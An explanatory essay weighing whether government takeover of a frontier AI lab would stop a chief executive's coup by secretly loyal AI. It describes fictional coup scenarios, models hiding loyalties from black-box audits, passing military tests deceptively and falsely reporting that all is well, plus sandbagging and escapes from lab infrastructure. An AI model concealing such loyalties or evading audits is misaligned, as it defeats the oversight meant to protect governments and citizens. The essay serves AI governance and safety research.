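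Employees can only report what they know, and a plotter with AI staff would not need to tell them much. But Davidson and colleagues do not expect full automation to happen all at once. For some time, human engineers would still be reading code and allocating computing power, and they would question a private cluster for the chief executive. A plotter would have to wait until these engineers were no longer in the way, but start while still ahead of the government.

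People also change jobs and take what they know with them. After the Hugging Face break-in, Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the risk of models hacking through their own infrastructure had been a focus of the job, and that the difficulty of defending against it was one reason for leaving. Some of this expertise reaches the government. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, now works at the California office that receives the labs' reports. Others who worked on the report have since joined the labs, including one of Chen's co-authors, who went to Anthropic, and an adviser, who went to OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) concludes that California still needs fuller information about serious incidents, stronger outside assessment, and a response to the possible automation of AI research.

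Rival labs may be better judges of a secret project than any official. They know roughly what a given amount of computing power should produce, they hire from the same pool of people, and they would have a great deal to lose if a competitor took over the country. But rivals do not always volunteer information about their own failures. According to Constantin, Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's only in the days after its announcement. Officials might also dismiss a rival's warning as an attempt to hurt a competitor. Davidson and colleagues argue that if one lab got far enough ahead, nobody outside it would have the expertise to audit its systems.

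Government testing bodies do not have that conflict of interest. Britain, Japan, Singapore and several other countries had set up AI safety or security institutes by 2025. Even without uncovering a plot, such a body could find that models were getting much better at hacking or at AI research, which would give officials reason to look harder at the labs. In the United States, however, federal assessment is voluntary, and a secretly loyal model might hide its abilities from the testers.

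The state has a decent chance of noticing a secret build-up of weapons. Even a factory with no human workers needs land, electricity, machinery and deliveries, and a company that bought enough of these to equip an army would probably attract attention. The state is much less likely to notice a lab leader preparing to hack the army's machines or tamper with the models that run them, because that work can take place entirely inside the data centres the lab already uses.

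## What taking over a lab would and would not fix

If the government discovers the plot in time and takes over the lab, it gains control of the data centres, the staff and the model weights, and it can lock the chief executive out. But any secret loyalty built into the models would remain after the takeover, so officials could end up running AI systems that still serve the person they have just removed.

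### How a loyalty spreads

According to Davidson and colleagues, a chief executive with obedient AI staff may only have to corrupt one generation of models. Each generation then helps design the next and passes the loyalty on, and eventually the army buys drones or communications software that these models have designed. The army may test everything it buys, but by then the models can put a lot of effort into passing the tests.

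A government takeover prevents the coup if it happens before the lab's leaders start making models loyal to themselves. After that, the government inherits those models, and possibly an army that relies on them. It could also end up with loyal models by buying them from the lab as a customer.

The new managers would need help to understand what they had seized, and the lab's own models would be the obvious source. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents already write more than 90 per cent of the code that goes into Anthropic's codebase, and that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what agents do inside the leading labs. The paper focuses on the risk from agents with goals of their own, but the lack of human review would also help a plotter. If the models that check the lab's work are also loyal to the plotter, they can falsely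 report that everything is fine.

Even a government that discovered the loyalty might struggle to undo the damage. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a 2028 scenario in which Chinese intelligence has corrupted a coding model that writes most new American software. The company finds out nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the corrupted code, so government and industry have to rewrite years' worth of it from scratch. A lab leader's models could cause the same sort of damage. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models at the time of writing lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on somebody's behalf, but that this could change soon.

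### Two stories in which the state has already stepped in

In one of the April 2025 report's fictional scenarios, state control of AI development does not prevent a coup. In 2030 the US government launches Project Prometheus, which puts all frontier AI development and computing power under a single authority, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has the systems make all future models loyal to him. The military tests the models rigorously but doesn't detect this loyalty, because no outside organisation has AI as good as the project's. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

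The government in this story already owns everything it could have seized. It closed or absorbed every rival lab, so none is left to check Reeves's work, and it has no staff inside the project who could object. It also gave Reeves very broad authority, which a more careful government could withhold.

In October 2025 Alex Kastner published a longer scenario, developed with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In it, the prospect of state intervention helps set off the plot. The chief executive of the leading lab expects the government to nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI, and has the models made secretly loyal before that can happen. The president then sets up an oversight committee and takes away the chief executive's special access. Later the government uses the Defense Production Act to shut down rival projects and give their computing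 power to the lab. The rivals insist on auditing its best model, but their own AI is too weak to find anything, and officials dismiss the rivals' suspicions as envy. Without any armed attack on the capital, the model quietly promotes the chief executive and undermines competitors until the president is a figurehead.

Both interventions fail in the scenario, and the second helps the plotter by removing the only people with the skill and motive to expose the plot. Kastner's team, who study such scenarios professionally, guess that the chance of a chief executive using AI to become dictator is between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming that humans don't first lose control to AI. The scenario depends on one company having a commanding lead, and on developers being able to give an AI system the goals they want while nobody can reliably check which goals it has. Kastner admits that this technical combination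 is awkward.

One reader doubted that subtle manipulation could do so much, because many people push hard for power and the losers would probably notice something odd. The reader guessed that slightly biased media and slight sabotage would multiply the chief executive's odds by ten at most. That would raise odds of one in a thousand to about one in a hundred. It would raise a 10 per cent chance to slightly better than even, but a lab leader who already had a 10 per cent chance would be a serious danger without any secret loyalty. The reader later noticed that the AI system in the scenario is meant to be far better at politics than any human, and conceded that such a system would more likely than not succeed. So the disagreement is mostly about how good AI will get at politics, and how soon.

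Kastner is more hopeful about governments than the plot suggests. Kastner thinks a government that took the danger seriously should be able to stop insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing AI systems from developing bad goals of their own. But the government would have to start overseeing everyone at the lab before the models could hide their goals.

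### What auditors can find

An alignment audit investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. Experiments can partly answer whether an audit would catch a secret loyalty, and Lamerton and Roger (2026) began to test this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They built test models from Qwen 2.5, a freely downloadable language model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models served one particular politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise, they behaved like ordinary assistants. They showed the loyalty in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations without such a cue from the user.

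The auditors could question the models but not look inside them. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew in advance:

| What the auditor knew | How often the loyalty showed |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% of responses |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% of responses |
| The above, and the circumstances that bring the loyalty out | 0% of responses |
| Whom the model serves, but not the circumstances | 0–17% of responses, depending on the model and the technique |
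| Both | 40–50% of automated audits, but some untampered models also looked loyal |

Auditors had some chance of success only when they knew whom the model serves. The figures in the fourth row are also less discouraging than they look, because they count single responses. If one response in ten gives the model away, an auditor who collects 30 independent responses has a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one such response (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). The auditor would still have to recognise it as more than a stray bad answer. The rate was also never above about 3 per cent in versions of the model trained on fewer harmful examples.

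A government that has just removed a chief executive knows whom to name when it tests the lab's models for secret loyalty. Even without a suspect, the list of people to test for may be short. The 2026 essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* counts about 25 people worth testing for first, mostly senior officials and lab executives, or between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training. The circumstances in which a model would act on that loyalty are harder to guess. Testing for 25 people in 1,000 possible circumstances, with 20 audits for each combination, would take 500,000 audits. Lamerton and Roger think such a search would cost too much, but a government that feared a coup might pay for it.

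Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 random samples from each of three data sets and rate how worrying they were. In the data set that was 12.5 per cent harmful, five of the seven samples given the highest rating were harmful, compared with about one in eight for samples picked at random. At 6.25 per cent it was three of five, compared with about one in 16, and at about 3 per cent it was one of three, compared with about one in 32. The counts are tiny, but an investigator needs only one harmful sample to start asking questions.

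Inspecting the data may not be enough either, because data that looks harmless can pass on hidden traits, according to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. The models Lamerton and Roger tested were small, with a crude, narrow loyalty, and they didn't try tools that look inside a model. A model that looked for ways to help its principal in every conversation might give itself away more often, or it might be clever enough not to. In an earlier exercise, described in *AuditBench* (2026), three of four teams found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. But in another study, questioning alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose.

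### What a government could demand

These results are a better argument for state intervention than the scenarios are. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to have the model's internals and training data, and ideally also the training code, the history of changes to that code, and the logs. A lab might refuse to show all this to an outside auditor, but a government with legal power over the lab could demand it and question the engineers. It could also retrain a suspect model without the plotter's involvement.

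But if the chief executive has deleted the records, or if AI systems did all the work and no engineer knows anything about it, officials may be able to investigate only by questioning the model. Davidson suggested to Filan that every lab should deposit a copy of its weights in a secure place, where the lab could not destroy it and investigators could test it years later with better techniques. Filan asked how anyone would know that the copy matched the model the lab was using. Davidson proposed comparing digital fingerprints of the two, and Filan suggested that the chips themselves could do the check.

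A deposit like this would build on Davidson's doubts about the company route: a plotter can be exposed later through stored models, an army runs many specialised systems, and it already looks for sabotage. These doubts are most reassuring when a lab leader is cautious and there is enough time to catch them. A test invented in five years would not help if the coup happened in two.

### The danger moves to officials

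A government that took over a lab and removed any hidden tampering from its models would still have to decide who gets to use them. A president who wanted exclusive access to the best AI would need a heavy intervention such as taking over the leading lab, and could justify it persuasively by citing the fear of a coup by the lab's chief executive.

Davidson and colleagues imagine how an executive coup might follow. A head of state moves all frontier AI into a new agency, citing national security, and gets personal access to a huge AI workforce with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslide victories. He uses AI to watch the population and bring cases against selected opponents. Then he launches a cyberattack on the country's infrastructure, blames a foreign state and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, hardly anyone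 can stop him.

A private lab can refuse a president's demands. Anthropic did so in 2026 and lost its defence work, but the Department of War could not rewrite the contract by itself. Nationalisation would remove this protection, because a lab inside the Department would have no contract to argue about. The protection is already weak, since other suppliers were willing to agree and Davidson expects a handful of companies to be in a poor position to bargain with a president.

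Davidson and colleagues give several reasons why a centralised project, a single national effort that replaces the competing labs, would make a coup easier. Nobody outside would understand its systems well enough to audit them, and its own audits would be unreliable. Without competitors, it would have less reason to share its best models, so fewer outsiders would have comparable models to use against a plotter. The army and the civil service would depend on one supplier, and any secret loyalty or security flaw in its systems would be present wherever they were used. There would also be no other labs of similar ability whose models could monitor the project's.

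Most of these points also apply to a private lab that has left its rivals far behind. According to the 2026 essay on secretly loyal AI, it is more likely than not that one company will pull ahead like this. If that happens, the government could have several competing labs only by first helping the others catch up. Otherwise, it would be choosing between a dominant lab run by a chief executive and one run by officials, and voters and courts have more power over officials than over a chief executive, at least at first.

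### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) goes through reasons to centralise that have nothing to do with coups. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do. With one project, Western labs would no longer race each other and skimp on safety to get ahead. The project could also afford better security, and would have fewer systems to defend against thieves.

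Neither gain is certain. Regulation could also slow a race between private labs, and competition sometimes makes labs safer, because they look for faults in each other's products. Pooling all the computing power might give the United States a longer lead over China, and therefore more time to pause when AI becomes dangerous. But China might centralise in response, and a government that had set up the project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. A single project would be harder to steal from, but it would also be a more attractive target. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation is probably bad on balance, because it concentrates power, but it calls this very uncertain. Forethought also published the April 2025 report, so the two are not independent sources. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers a joint project between countries,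 though it also counts concentration of power among the risks.

In the interview with Filan, Davidson is less opposed to centralisation than the scenarios might suggest. A national project carefully designed to prevent coups could be safer than the present arrangement, in which very little constrains either the labs or a president who wants unrestricted AI from them. Davidson would still prefer several regulated labs, with rules on transparency and safety, and thinks even two would provide much of the benefit, since each could audit the other's models for secret loyalties.

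A second lab reduces the risk only if the labs' systems can stop each other, as in Davidson's example, where one lab's model controls a robot and another lab's model can shut it down. Without that check, a second lab can increase the risk. Suppose each lab has an independent 5 per cent chance of harbouring a secret loyalty. The chance that both do is only 0.25 per cent (0.05²), but the chance that at least one does is almost 10 per cent (1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.098), about twice as high as with a single lab. If a plotter needs only a tenth of the army's AI systems, as Davidson suggested, and the rest stand by, a secret loyalty in either lab's systems could be enough for a coup.

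### Safeguards for a centralised project

If a government does centralise AI, Davidson and colleagues want it to limit what any one person can do with the result. Their proposals include:

- as little centralisation as possible, with a public-private partnership in preference to nationalisation, and several organisations selling access to the models that the project trains
- oversight by several public bodies, including legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries
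- formal rules that the AI must follow the law, that nobody may use it for personal or party advantage, and that the project must share its best capabilities with several independent groups
- checks and balances among the project's senior officials, so that none of them can decide too much alone
- audits for secret loyalties, and security that works against even the most senior insiders
- military AI from several suppliers, with control spread among many officers, and off-switches that people can operate and that do not depend on the AI's good behaviour.

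Forethought adds restrictions on the project itself, such as a ban on political lobbying or on buying media companies.

Reeves could hardly have succeeded under these rules, because courts and legislators would have been watching the project, outsiders would have had access to models of similar ability, and the combat robots would have come from more than one supplier. But the rules would be hard to keep in force. Competing labs check each other because they want to survive as businesses, whereas a president or a legislature can repeal a rule. Forethought had not seen a plan that seemed anywhere near robust enough to hold a very powerful project to its own checks.

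An emergency takeover would also be a bad time to write the rules. Officials would be in a hurry and would want as few people as possible to know. Whoever took charge could plausibly say that checks had to wait until the danger passed. Davidson told Filan that researchers should, beforehand, work out the structure of a centralised project in detail and draft the contracts between governments and labs.
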